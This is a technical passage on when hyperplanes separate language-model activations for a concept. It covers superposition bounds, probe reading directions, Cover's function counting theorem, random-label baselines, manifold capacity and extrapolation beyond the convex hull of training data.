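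Linear probes could read grammatical form at every depth. In English, their accuracy stayed close to 90% to 100%, and selectivity was between about 0.4 and 0.6. Dictionary form became harder to read in deeper layers. Accuracy fell from an initial 80% to 100% in English, and from 95% to 25% in Turkish.

The nonlinear probes were slightly more accurate than the linear ones for dictionary form, but on average they were less selective for both properties. Some of their advantage therefore came from memorising words, so a small lead in accuracy is poor evidence that no hyperplane separates a concept.

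Li and Subramani's linear and nonlinear probes both become less accurate at recovering a word's dictionary form in deeper layers. This is weaker than their conclusion that the encoding becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. If deeper layers kept the information and only encoded it differently, a sufficiently flexible probe should have stayed accurate. The nonlinear probe, which has 64 hidden neurons, may be too small to recover the information, or the deeper layers may retain less of it. The task is also hard for any probe, because there are many more dictionary forms than grammatical ones, and rare words accounted for most of the errors.

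## Many concepts stored in few dimensions

A concept can also lack a separating hyperplane because the model stores too many other concepts alongside it. A layer has a few thousand dimensions, and text involves far more concepts than that. They could all fit if, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, each feature (a property of the input that the model represents) has its own direction and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

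Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, linear representation and linear accessibility, which means that a single linear step can read each feature. They show that the first claim does not imply the second, although Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that linear representations make features "linearly accessible".

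### Two separate claims

Suppose that there are m features, and that feature i has the value zᵢ for a given input, or 0 if it is absent. Linear representation means that every activation has the form

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where the vector aᵢ is the storing direction of feature i. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a reading vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x stays within a small error ε of zᵢ. If a feature is simply present or absent, with values 1 and 0, a perfect probe needs less. The score bᵢ·x only has to exceed some threshold exactly when the feature is present.

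If no storing direction is a weighted sum of the others, the second claim follows from the first. Each feature then has a reading vector orthogonal to all the other storing directions, and a hyperplane separates it whatever else the input contains. But d dimensions can hold at most d such directions. In superposition, features interfere, meaning the presence of one changes the score of another's probe. Whether the probes still work depends on k, the largest number of features active (nonzero) in any one input.

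### Three features in the plane

Let d = 2 and let three features have the storing directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). These are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero. If each feature is present or absent and at most two are active, a probe with w = a₁ gives these scores:

| Active features | Score of the probe for feature 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
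| none | 0 |
| 2, or 3 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 |

A threshold of 0.25 classifies every case correctly. By symmetry, the other two features have equally good probes, so two dimensions hold three readable features.

When all three are active, the activation is a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = (0, 0), the same as when none are active. The concept set and the rest set then share a point, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can separate them.

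A separating hyperplane may not exist even when the activation determines every feature. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies features with values between 0 and 1, again with three features, two dimensions and at most two features active. Let the concept be "feature 1 is above 0.5". With the directions above, the activations 0.6a₁ + a₂ and 0.6a₁ + a₃ both have the concept. Their average is 0.1a₁, which lacks the concept because it is the activation of an input with feature 1 at 0.1 and the other features at 0. So no line separates the activations with the concept from those without it, although a nonlinear decoder could recover all three feature values exactly.

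For features that are present or absent, the hull criterion gives an exact condition when every combination of up to k features can occur. Feature i has no perfect probe exactly when

aᵢ = Σ cⱼaⱼ, summed over the other features,

for some weights cⱼ between −1 and 1 whose positive part adds up to at most k and whose negative part adds up to at most k − 1 in absolute value. Moving the negative terms to the left puts a point of the concept hull on that side and a point of the rest hull on the other. In the example, a₁ = −a₂ − a₃, so the negative weights add up to 2 in absolute value. That rules out a perfect probe for k = 3 but not for k = 2.

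When the number of features m exceeds the number of dimensions d, some weighted sum of the directions that store the features is zero, with weights that are not all zero. We can then write the direction whose weight is largest in absolute value as a weighted sum of the others, with weights between −1 and 1. So in superposition, at least one feature has no perfect probe once enough features can be active together.

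Linear separation can fail when just two features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks arranged the five feature directions, a₁ to a₅ in order, as a regular pentagon. If each feature is either present or absent and only one is active at a time, a line can separate the activations with any given feature from those without it. If two can be active, no line can do this for feature 1. The average of a₁ + a₃ and a₁ + a₄, which both include feature 1, is 0.19a₁. This point lies between the origin, where no feature is active, and a₂ + a₅ = 0.62a₁, where feature 1 is absent, so the convex hulls of the activations with and without feature 1 meet.

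### How many dimensions are enough

About k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store m features with k active if the decoder can be nonlinear. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements. The decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the given activation. If the directions used to store the features are suitable, that list is always the correct one.

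Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs more dimensions. At least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, and order k² log m are enough. In every case the required number of dimensions grows logarithmically with m, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer. The main difference is that the requirement grows roughly as k² for a linear decoder.

The upper bound comes from choosing the storing directions at random. Give each aᵢ coordinates of 1/√d or −1/√d with random signs, and use bᵢ = aᵢ. Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is an average of d random signs, so its absolute value is at least μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that this happens for any pair is below 1 once d is at least 4 ln(m)/μ². Some choice of signs therefore keeps every dot product below μ in absolute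 value. At most k active features then shift a probe's score by less than kμ. With μ = 1/(2k), the shift is less than 1/2, so a threshold of 1/2 classifies every feature correctly. This takes 16k² ln m dimensions.

The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of storing directions and probes. For features that are present or absent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Scale each probe so that its own feature alone gives a score of 1. Its threshold then lies between 0 and 1.
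2. Suppose that 2k other features each shift this score by more than about 1/k. At least k of them shift it in the same direction. If they raise it, those k together push the score above 1 without the feature. If they lower it, k − 1 of them cancel the feature when it is present. So each working probe responds this strongly to fewer than 2k other features.
3. Link two features if either one's probe responds strongly to the other. Each feature has fewer than 4k links on average. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there are at least m/(4k + 1) features with no links among them.
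4. Arrange the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ for these features in a square matrix. It has 1s on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere. Noga Alon proved that such a matrix must have a high rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows. But the rank cannot exceed d, because the vectors have d coordinates.

This version applies directly to separating hyperplanes because each probe may have its own threshold. Garg and colleagues state this version for k below √m. They add that applying an increasing function such as relu to the score does not help, because it cannot change which of two activations scores higher.

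### What the formulas give for a million features

The theorems do not fix the constants in front of these formulas. With all constants set to 1, natural logarithms and m = 1,000,000, they give:

| Active features | Nonlinear, k ln(m/k) | Linear, needed: (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | Linear, sufficient: k² ln m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,155 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues quote the values 920 and 20,000 for 100 active features. They conclude that a typical width of 4,096 is ample for nonlinear recovery and far too small for linear recovery. The claim about nonlinear recovery is plausible, but the proof does not rule out linear recovery at this width. With these numbers, step 3 has about 2,500 unlinked features, so the rank of their matrix is at most 2,500, which is below 4,096.

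The random construction is no more informative here. For a million features with 100 active at once, 16k² ln m is about 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature. At a width of 4,096, the construction guarantees perfect probes for a million features only if at most four are active at once. The true limit on active features could be much higher.

### Perfect probes and rare errors

The factor k² comes from the worst combination of features, in which all the interference has the same sign. Each of the k active features shifts a score by about 1/√d, so the total in that case is about k/√d. When the signs are random, as in a typical combination, much of the interference cancels and the total is about √(k/d).

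Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses this to derive a bound that is linear in k. Fix any one combination of k active features and draw the storing directions at random. Without other noise, every feature's score is within ε of its value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With a million features, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, a width of 4,096 allows 26 active features, compared with four in the worst case. For 100 active features, the bound requires about 15,300 dimensions. Noise in the activations uses up part of the same tolerance ε.

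This guarantee applies to one combination at a time, so a given set of storing directions can still fail on a few of the others. A single failure rules out a perfect probe, so the guarantee does not imply that a separating hyperplane exists. Vompa's bound is more relevant for a monitor that can tolerate occasional errors, though it assumes that the model stores concepts in random directions, which no one has confirmed.

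### Reading directions and storing directions

The random construction reads each feature along the direction that stores it, but the two directions need not be the same. A reading vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' storing directions, but the storing directions may be far from orthogonal to one another. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot products with the two storing directions are 1 and 0. The second coordinate carries no information about cats by itself, but the vector weights it as heavily as the first in order to subtract the contribution of "happy".

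*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same geometry in brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

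If the concept set and the rest set have the same covariance matrix Σ and their means differ by Δμ, the direction that best separates them relative to their spread is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, Δμ = (3, 0), the two coordinates have variances 1.02 and 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Then w is proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first, although the means differ only in the first. Multiplying w by Σ recovers the direction in which the means differ, (1, 0).

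Even the difference of means may not be the direction in which the model stores the concept, because it includes any other feature that is more common in one set of examples than in the other. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from contrasting examples can pick up such features.

Garg and colleagues show how far apart a feature's reading and storing directions can be. If c₁, …, c_m, a* and b* are nearly orthogonal unit vectors, and aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*, then bᵢ·aᵢ is still about 1, and bᵢ·aⱼ is still about 0 for different features. But each feature's reading and storing directions are about 84 degrees apart, while the storing directions of any two features are only about 26 degrees apart. This arrangement needs long vectors, because if all storing and reading vectors have length 1 and the error ε is close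 to zero, each feature's two directions nearly coincide.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared such directions in three current models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the spread within each set, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. For truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

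They also steered the models by adding each direction to the activations, scaled so that each disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that best separated the concept had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. A direction that separates a concept well is therefore not always good for changing the model's behaviour.

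The fitted direction also depends on which combinations of features the sample contains. In the three-feature example, suppose the sample includes every case except features 1 and 3 together. The line with the largest margin then has w = (√3/2, 1/2) and a threshold of 0.43. It separates the sample, but the missing combination scores 0, which is below the threshold, so the line fails to detect feature 1 there. The line with w = a₁ classifies every case correctly.

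Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of gap on synthetic activations with graded features. With up to 500 features, linear probes reached 83% accuracy on combinations absent from training. A nonlinear decoder that had to learn the directions that store the features reached 92%, and one given the true directions reached about 97%.

### From the model of sums to real activations

All of these bounds assume that activations are exact sums of feature directions. The exclusive-ors that Marks could read in LLaMA-2-13B show that this is not always true. Whether the assumption holds also depends on what counts as a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. It cites a small model trained on move sequences of the board game Othello. Linear probes for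 whether a disc was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A disc's colour is an exclusive-or of its ownership and whose turn it is, so a model can make either colour or ownership linearly readable without the other.

The worst-case combinations may also never occur. Vompa notes that features which often appear together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so each strengthens the other's score. The risk then comes from unusual texts, such as one about Christmas in July.

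The bounds also concern all m features at once, but a researcher usually needs a probe for only one. A model can store an important feature along a direction orthogonal to all the others, and a hyperplane then separates that feature for any k. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored the two most important features this way when features were often active. Any particular concept may therefore have a perfect probe even if the layer is too narrow to make every feature readable.

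No one knows m or k for a real language model, so we cannot use the formulas to determine whether its features are linearly accessible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes on Gemma-2-2B's activations with probes on the output of a nonlinear decoder. Over eight text classification tasks, the linear probes on the activations averaged 95.6% accuracy and the probes on the decoder output averaged 95.8%. Using linear probes on the activations evidently lost little accuracy for these concepts, unless the decoder had learned poor storing directions, which was its main weakness on synthetic data. The test texts also resembled the training texts, and no public benchmark yet withholds known combinations of concepts from training.

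## When high dimension makes any labelling separable

If the activations have enough dimensions, some hyperplane separates a sample under almost any labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. A probe that classifies the sample perfectly is therefore not always evidence of a concept.

### Samples of up to d + 1 activations

A sample of at most d + 1 activations is in general position if no activation lies in the flat space (the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) through the others. For every labelling of such a sample, some hyperplane separates the two classes with a gap. A larger sample is in general position if no hyperplane contains more than d of its activations.

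The proof only requires solving linear equations. Give each of the N activations xᵢ a label yᵢ of 1 or −1, and look for w and b such that

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

These are N equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels if the vectors x̃ᵢ = (xᵢ, 1) are linearly independent. If they were not, some weighted sum c₁x̃₁ + … + c_N x̃_N would be zero with at least one nonzero weight, say c₁. Every x̃ᵢ has last coordinate 1, so the weights cᵢ would sum to zero. Solving for x₁ would then give it as a weighted sum of the other activations, with weights that add up to 1, so x₁ would lie in the flat space through them, which general position rules out.

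For example, among the six activations in the plane, (3, 3) and (4, 2) have the concept and (1, 1) does not. Suppose someone labels only (3, 3) as having it. The three equations give w = (−0.5, 1.5) and b = −2, and this probe reproduces the labels exactly, including the wrong one for (4, 2).

The guarantee does not set a minimum margin. If an activation lies very close to the flat space through the others, w may have to be very long, which makes the margin, 1/‖w‖, very small.

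The guarantee stops at d + 1 points, because by Radon's theorem any d + 2 points in d dimensions have a labelling that no hyperplane can separate. *Linear Separability* expresses this limit as the VC dimension of linear classifiers, which is d + 1, the largest number of points for which they can produce every labelling.

### Cover's count

For larger samples, Thomas Cover's function counting theorem gives the exact number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate. For N points in general position in d dimensions, this number is

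L(N, d) = 2[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from N − 1, and is zero if k exceeds N − 1. The count includes the two labellings that put every point in the same class. Textbooks usually cite Cover's 1965 article, but the result also appears in Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, which credits several earlier proofs and traces their method to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

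The derivation adds one point at a time. When a new point p is added to a separable labelling of N points, at least one label for p keeps the sample separable, because any separating hyperplane that misses p puts it on one side or the other. Both labels work exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through p. A tiny shift of that hyperplane puts p on either side without changing how the other points are classified. Conversely, if one separating probe gives p a positive score and another gives it a negative score, some weighted average of the two probes gives p a score of zero and still classifies the other N points correctly.

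The number of new labellings is therefore L(N, d) plus the number of labellings that a hyperplane through p can separate. Requiring a score of zero at p is one linear equation on w and b, which leaves d free numbers instead of d + 1. That is as many as a probe has in d − 1 dimensions, and projecting the points accordingly gives a count of L(N, d − 1). Hence

L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1).

The starting values are L(1, d) = 2, because a single point can have either label, and L(N, 0) = 2, because a probe with no weights gives every point the same label. Since C(N−1, k) + C(N−1, k−1) = C(N, k), the formula satisfies both the recursion and the starting values. Orhan (2014) gives the same argument in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* for hyperplanes through the origin, where d replaces d + 1.

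In the plane, the formula gives these counts:

| Points | Possible labellings | Separable labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 58 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 134 |

With four points at the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are the exclusive-or and its reverse. The six activations in the plane are in general position, so a line can separate exactly half of their 64 labellings. As long as the points are in general position, moving them can change which labellings are separable, but not how many.

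### The fall at 2(d + 1)

Dividing L(N, d) by the 2^N possible labellings gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This probability equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N = 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, and at most d heads is as likely as at most d tails. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probability is one half.

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096 coordinates, which gives the following probabilities. The probabilities for 8,000 to 8,400 points use a normal approximation to the coin tosses, as Orhan suggests.

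| Activations | Probability that a random labelling is separable |
|---|---|
| up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,100 | 85% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,300 | 12% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 | about 1 in 10^17 |

At 4,098 activations, all but two of the 2^4,098 labellings are still separable. Almost all of the fall in the proportion of separable labellings happens between 8,000 and 8,400 activations. Cover concludes that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. In *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, Levin (2026) overstates this slightly by describing nearly all labellings of 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions as separable. The proportion is one half for hyperplanes through the origin, which Levin counts.

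37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a blog article on pattern recognition, objects that this reasoning treats all labellings as equally likely, which is never true of real classes. Cover's count indeed does not give the probability that spam is separable from other email, but it can be used to judge whether chance could explain a perfect probe. For 4,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a perfect probe is no evidence that the labels have anything to do with the activations, but for 9,000 activations in the same space, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

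Dimension alone does not explain the earlier result that all 45 pairs of digits in the MNIST test set were separable. Each pair has about 2,000 images, well above the 1,570 at which half of all labellings are separable in 784 dimensions. In Wei and colleagues' vision model, the vectors after GELU had 76,800 coordinates for 100,000 images. Half of all labellings are separable at 153,602 points in that many dimensions, so practically every labelling of 100,000 points in general position is separable. But most of those labellings split the sample about evenly, whereas each real class had only 500 images, so this count does not show whether dimension alone would make such small classes separable. Tests on random groups of 500 images would show how far dimension explains the perfect probes for 177 classes. Dimension cannot explain why training the model raised the number of perfect probes, because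 training left the number of coordinates unchanged.

Cover also extends the count to curved boundaries whose equations are linear in their coefficients, by replacing d + 1 with the number of coefficients. A quadratic boundary in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients, so a quadratic probe can fit any labelling of up to that many activations in suitably general position.

### Activations that are not in general position

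Cover notes that independent random points are in general position with probability 1 exactly when every hyperplane has probability zero. A Gaussian cloud meets this condition, but a model that produces only finitely many different activations does not. When general position fails, the formula for L(N, d) gives an upper limit on the number of separable labellings, so a perfect probe is even stronger evidence against chance than the table indicates.

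Separability fails most simply when two inputs have the same activation but different labels, because no hyperplane can put the same point on both sides. This can happen when two emails open with the same sentence and the activations are taken at the end of that sentence.

If the activations lie in a flat space of r dimensions, where r is less than d, then r replaces d in the formula. LayerNorm, for example, removes one dimension when it subtracts the mean.

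Adding feature vectors together can remove many more dimensions. If the activation for "The capital of France is Paris" is p(France) + q(Paris), then the 10,000 combinations of 100 countries with 100 capitals lie in a flat space of at most 198 dimensions, however wide the model is. Levin argues that the exclusive-or, which no line can separate in two dimensions, becomes trivial to separate in two thousand. But the extra width helps only if the model does more than add the two features' vectors.

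Published estimates of dimension can be misleading here. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used two methods to estimate the dimension of a model's activations during a reasoning task, and both gave about 10. One measures how many directions account for most of the variation, and the other uses distances between nearest neighbours. Neither shows that the activations lie in a flat 10-dimensional space.

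The points (t, t², …, t^d) form a one-dimensional curve, yet any labelling of d + 1 distinct points on it is separable. A hyperplane contains such a point only if t solves a polynomial equation of degree at most d, which has at most d solutions. No hyperplane can therefore contain d + 1 of the points, so they are in general position. When data vary only slightly in most directions, a separating hyperplane usually still exists, but its margin is small.

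### One point against exponentially many

If only one activation has the concept, a hyperplane can usually separate it from far more than 2(d + 1) others. Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin proved several results of this kind, which they call stochastic separation theorems. Levin cites their work to support the view that high-dimensional space has an exponential capacity for linear separation.

The simplest version assumes N points that are independent and uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 1. Let a be one of them, let u = a/‖a‖ be its direction, and choose a number r between 0 and 1. The probe uses w = u and a threshold of r, and it can fail in only two ways:

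- The point a may have length r or less. This has probability r^d, because a ball of radius r has r^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1.
- Some other point x may have u·x > r. Such points lie in a cap of the ball, which fits inside half a ball of radius √(1 − r²). The probability for each point is therefore at most ½(1 − r²)^(d/2).

The probability that a hyperplane separates a from all the others is therefore at least

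1 − r^d − ½(N − 1)(1 − r²)^(d/2).

With d = 100 and r = 0.9, this probability exceeds 99.99% even for 10^30 other points. A similar calculation shows that, with d = 100 and a million points, the probability that every point can be separated from all the others by its own hyperplane is above 99.9%.

Gorban and Tyukin proposed using such hyperplanes to correct individual errors of a trained AI system without retraining it. A hyperplane that separates the one input the system got wrong from the other inputs could trigger a different response to that input without changing the responses to the others.

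The theorem makes strong assumptions. Other versions allow points in a cube whose coordinates are independent and all vary enough, or more general distributions, but every version requires the points to spread over many dimensions without concentrating in a small volume. Real activations have correlated coordinates and form clusters. In 10 dimensions, the formula guarantees at most about a 54% chance of separating one point from 1,000 others. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorems are about separating single points, so they do not apply to a concept such as spam, which covers many activations.

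### Separable samples in real models

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked in *RAPTOR* how often training samples for probes are separable. They used six datasets of short texts with yes-or-no labels and took the last-token activations at each of 28 layers, giving 168 samples. On each sample, they trained three linear support vector machines with very high penalties for errors (C = 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸), and counted the sample as separable if any of the three made no training errors. By this test, 152 of the 168 samples were separable.

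The table compares these counts with accuracy on texts held out from training. The accuracies come from Gao and colleagues' main experiment, which covered six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The figures are averages over all layers, and the ranges show the lowest and highest values among the models.

| Dataset | Separable layers, out of 28 | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sarcastic headlines | 28 | 85–94% |
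| film reviews | 26 | 88–93% |
| statements about cities | 26 | 88–97% |
| hate speech | 26 | 71–77% |
| common claims | 24 | 69–74% |
| CounterFact statements | 22 | 69–85% |

Hate speech and statements about cities were separable at the same number of layers, but the probes were far more accurate on new statements about cities than on new texts in the hate speech task. A perfect fit to the training sample evidently predicts little about accuracy on new texts.

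Gao and colleagues report that the fitting routine gave convergence warnings in a nontrivial fraction of runs, so they treat the test as a diagnostic, not as definitive proof. The warnings matter mainly for the 16 failures, because a probe with no training errors separates the sample even if the routine has not converged. The linear program would settle those 16 cases. As a check, they ran a perceptron for up to 2,000 passes through each sample, and it reached zero errors in 144 cases.

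They attribute the frequent separability to having few samples relative to the number of dimensions. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the separability comes from dimension and how much from the concepts.

### Random labels and held-out accuracy

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn labels that are unrelated to the concept. For example, the control task for a probe that predicts a word's part of speech gives each word in the vocabulary the same random label everywhere it appears. Li and Subramani's selectivity score follows this method.

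A probe can do well on a control task even on new sentences, because many words reappear with the same labels. High accuracy on such a task shows that the probe can memorise words. Chun and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's work as evidence that linear probes can reach high accuracy on random tasks in high-dimensional spaces.

If each input's label is instead set by its own fair coin toss, a probe may still fit the training sample perfectly. Its expected accuracy on new inputs is 50%, because a new input's activation carries no information about its label.

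Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used this kind of baseline in a study of nine models that answer questions about images. They asked each model 1,000 questions, once with the real image and once with a black image. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activation at the last text token whether the image was real, and tested it with five-fold cross-validation. At the best layer, held-out accuracy was at least 0.99 in all nine models.

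The baseline used the 1,000 activations with real images from three of the models. A random half were labelled 1 and the rest 0. Held-out accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53.

Hong and Quan conclude that the probes do not merely exploit a tendency of any two sets of inputs to be separable. The random-label baseline cannot show this, because a probe trained on random labels for a single set of inputs scores at chance on held-out data whatever the model represents. The baseline does check that no information about the labels leaks from the training data into the test. Ruling out the tendency would require probes that compare two sets of real images that differ in some unimportant way. The accuracy of 0.99 is still meaningful, because a probe that separated its training data only because of high dimension would fail on held-out data.

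Before fitting each probe, Hong and Quan also reduced the activations to the 128 directions in which they varied most. A random labelling of 800 training activations in 128 dimensions is almost never separable, since the chance of separability has already fallen to half at 258 activations. In the models' full width of several thousand dimensions, the probe could have fitted all 800 random labels perfectly without improving held-out accuracy.

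An unusual result from Llama-3.2-11B illustrates the effect of repeated activations. Probe accuracy started at 0.19 in the first layers, far below chance. Image information reaches the text only through special attention layers later in the model, so before those layers a question should have the same activation with the real image as with the black one. Each activation then appears once with each label. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe tends to give the test copy the training copy's label, which is the wrong one. By layer 4, accuracy was 1.00.

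### Two different questions

Whether a sample is separable depends only on the convex hulls of its two classes of activations. Held-out accuracy measures how well one particular hyperplane classifies activations outside the sample, so neither separability nor high held-out accuracy implies the other.

The separability of a training sample may give no reason to prefer either label for a new activation. Suppose the training sample has at most d activations and remains in general position when we add a new one. The enlarged sample has at most d + 1 activations, so it is separable with either label for the new one. Some perfect probe for the training sample therefore classifies the new activation as having the concept, and another classifies it as lacking it.

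Cover calls such a new point ambiguous. If all separable labellings of the training sample are equally likely, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is L(N, d − 1)/L(N, d). This probability is 1 for up to d training activations and about 98% for 8,194 activations in 4,096 dimensions. It falls to about 11% with ten training activations for each of the probe's d + 1 adjustable numbers.

With real concepts, a probe's accuracy depends on which of the available hyperplanes the fitting method picks. Gao and colleagues compared a fixed, weak penalty on w with one tuned on separate data. For hate speech in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged over all layers was 67.6% with the fixed penalty and 75.0% with the tuned one. Both averages cover the same layers and activations, so the difference came from the choice of hyperplane.

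An inseparable sample can still produce an excellent probe. If two labellers disagree about one email in 10,000 and the sample includes both labels, no hyperplane separates the sample perfectly, but one that classifies all the other emails correctly may also be right about nearly every new one. Generalisation theory covers how far a hyperplane's performance on a sample carries over to new activations.

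### Manifold capacity

In d dimensions, any labelling of at most d + 1 activations in general position is separable. Manifold capacity instead measures how separable two classes are, based on how far researchers can reduce the number of dimensions, by projecting the activations onto random subspaces, before the classes stop being separable. Here, a manifold is the set of activations in one class.

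Chun and colleagues write N* for the smallest number of random dimensions in which the classes still separate. They define the capacity as 2/N*, where 2 is the number of classes. A high capacity means a few random dimensions are enough to separate the classes.

They calculate N* without trying out projections. Each activation xᵢ has a label yᵢ of 1 or −1, and V is the cone of all sums of the signed activations yᵢxᵢ with nonnegative weights. Then

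N* = the average of ‖Π(t)‖²,

where t is a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates and Π(t) is the point of V nearest to t. The method uses hyperplanes through the origin, so a vector w separates the classes if it has a positive dot product with every signed activation. The projected classes are separable exactly when the random subspace contains such a w. If the signed activations all point in similar directions, the cone is narrow and many choices of w work, so even a small random subspace is likely to contain one. If the cone is wide, few choices work and the subspace has to be larger.

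By Cover's count, half of all labellings of N points in N/2 dimensions are separable by a hyperplane through the origin. With random labels, the baseline for N* is therefore about half the number of activations.

Chun and colleagues applied the measure to models that reason in writing before they answer. In one task, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", working through the parts in a fixed order. On expressions with 31 operations, it answered correctly in 254 of 256 cases, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately. The researchers then chose one part of the expression, split the activations at a given stage of the reasoning by whether that part was true or false, and calculated the capacity.

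With 256 activations, random labels give an N* of about 128 and a capacity of about 0.016. The capacity for a given part rose sharply just before the model wrote that part's value, then fell close to the random baseline. It rose again, though less, when a later step required the value. This second rise occurred even when the prompt made the model write asterisks in place of the intermediate values, so it was not simply preparation for writing the value again. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and in a task of judging from a written description whether an applicant met a set of criteria.

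The accuracy of a trained linear probe stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two parts, although the capacity had already dropped. Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains the information, and high capacity as a sign that the information is ready for use in computation.

The first half of this interpretation is well supported, but the second is less certain. A random projection has no preferred direction, so capacity is high when the difference between the classes is large compared with other variation in the activations. But a trained probe can find a direction in which the classes differ only slightly. The model's later layers are also trained and may use that direction, so low capacity does not show that the information is unavailable to them.

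## Whether the hyperplane holds for new activations

The convex hull of a labelled sample from the concept set lies inside the hull of the full set and is usually much smaller. A hyperplane can pass between the hulls of the concept and rest samples and still cut through the hull of the full concept set or rest set. It then misclassifies some activations that are not in the samples.

### Where the sample settles the label

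All perfect probes for a sample classify some new activations the same way. For example, they all classify any activation in the convex hull of the sample's concept activations as having the concept.

All perfect probes also give the same label to some activations outside the hull. In the six-point example, (6, 5) lies outside the concept triangle, but the segment from (6, 5) to the rest activation (1, 1) passes through (4, 3.4), which is inside the triangle. If a perfect probe put (6, 5) on the "absent" side with (1, 1), then (4, 3.4) would be on that side too, which is impossible because the whole triangle is on the other side. Every perfect probe therefore gives (6, 5) a positive score. The label for (0, 5) depends on the probe, since the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 puts it with the concept and the line x₁ = 2.5 puts it with the rest.

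These probes can all agree on a label that is wrong, as they do for the earlier example of an email at (4, 3) that lacks the concept.

### New activations rarely fall inside the hull

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as prediction at a point inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation as prediction anywhere else. They argue that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

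Their main theoretical support is Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem about n random points in a d-dimensional ball. As Bárány (2001) restates it, the probability that no point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if n is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if n is above d·2^(d/2). For d = 100, these thresholds are about 10^13 and 10^17.

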